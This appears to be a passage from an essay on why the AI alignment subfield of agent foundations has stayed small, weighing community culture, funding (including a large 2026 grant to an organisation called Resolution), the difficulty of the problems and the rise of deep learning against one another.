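Singular learning theory is a closer match in difficulty. It uses advanced geometry to study how learning is affected when many different settings of a neural network produce the same behaviour. If a model multiplies its input by a and then by b, for example, the settings 2 and 3 do the same as 1 and 6. Much of ordinary statistics assumes that different settings give different behaviour. According to Resolution, Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to apply the theory to alignment, so difficult mathematics and rationalist colleagues evidently didn't deter him. But the theory is about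 the networks that companies train, whereas much of agent foundations is about ideal agents that nobody can build.

Cooperative AI, which studies how AI systems can cooperate with each other and with people, also overlaps with agent foundations because both use game theory. It recruits through universities. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026) reports 240 applications for its doctoral fellowships, 35% more than in 2025. Applicants could stay in their own departments and earn a normal degree, so they risked much less than someone leaving a job for ten weeks at Dovetail.

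### What the community contributed

Many of the new ways into the field were started by people already in the community. Altair is a former MIRI fellow who has been around the community since about 2010. Gillen wants Resolution's team to continue the "MIRI-adjacent tradition", which he credits with ideas including logical induction, functional decision theory, reflective oracles and infra-Bayesianism. Thornley's work on shutdown started from a problem MIRI had posed. Ngo thinks Yudkowsky is overconfident but also credits him with breaking new ground.

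The culture around MIRI may have kept some researchers out of agent foundations, but it also produced the field. Without this community, academics would still have had AIXI, decision theory and the economics of incentives, and some of them might eventually have asked how a machine could trust its successor. But MIRI made this a research topic and paid people to work on it.

### Money, difficulty and deep learning

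If a lack of paid jobs kept the field small, the number of researchers should rise and fall with funding, whoever provides it. MIRI's early growth fits this. In its 2016 fundraiser, 251 donors gave $589,248 towards a target of $750,000. Later donations made up the difference, but MIRI still described itself as fairly short of funds for hiring. Orthogonal, a European group focused on agent foundations, planned to hire more researchers only if it could afford to. But MIRI had plenty of money by 2018 and chose to spend most of the increase on software research, so the shortage of agent foundations jobs in those years was partly its own decision.

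If the difficulty of the problems was the main obstacle, we would expect people to enter the field and then struggle. Kwa's experience fits this, as does the time Dovetail's fellows needed to get started. Difficulty doesn't explain the shortage of applicants as well, since people who have never tried the problems don't know how hard they are, though they may have heard that researchers can work for years and produce little.

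The rise of deep learning should have helped any subject that studies neural networks, whatever community it came from, and drawn people away from theories that don't. Both interpretability and singular learning theory fit this pattern. The rise of deep learning also helps explain why MIRI moved away from agent foundations, since its leaders thought the technology was advancing too fast for the theory to catch up. Gillen agrees that his team's work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligent AI arrives soon, and thinks that delaying such AI is generally more important than technical research.

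If funders' preferences affect recruitment, it should change suddenly when a large funder changes its mind. According to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*, Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, gave around $12 million to technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024. In 2026, renamed Coefficient Giving, it awarded $160 million to Resolution alone. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $52 million of this depends on hiring and on how much computing power Resolution needs. Resolution pays well above what universities and nonprofits normally offer. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported that it was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months.

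Only five of them were on the agent foundations team when Gillen announced it. Resolution doesn't currently plan to hire people who need a lot of mentoring, and it admits that this could leave them with fewer opportunities. Gillen's team hopes to take on interns and junior researchers later. If many mathematicians and philosophers with no ties to the community apply then, money was probably a bigger obstacle than culture. If nearly all the applicants are still LessWrong readers, the insularity claim will look stronger, because most outsiders will have stayed away despite the good pay.
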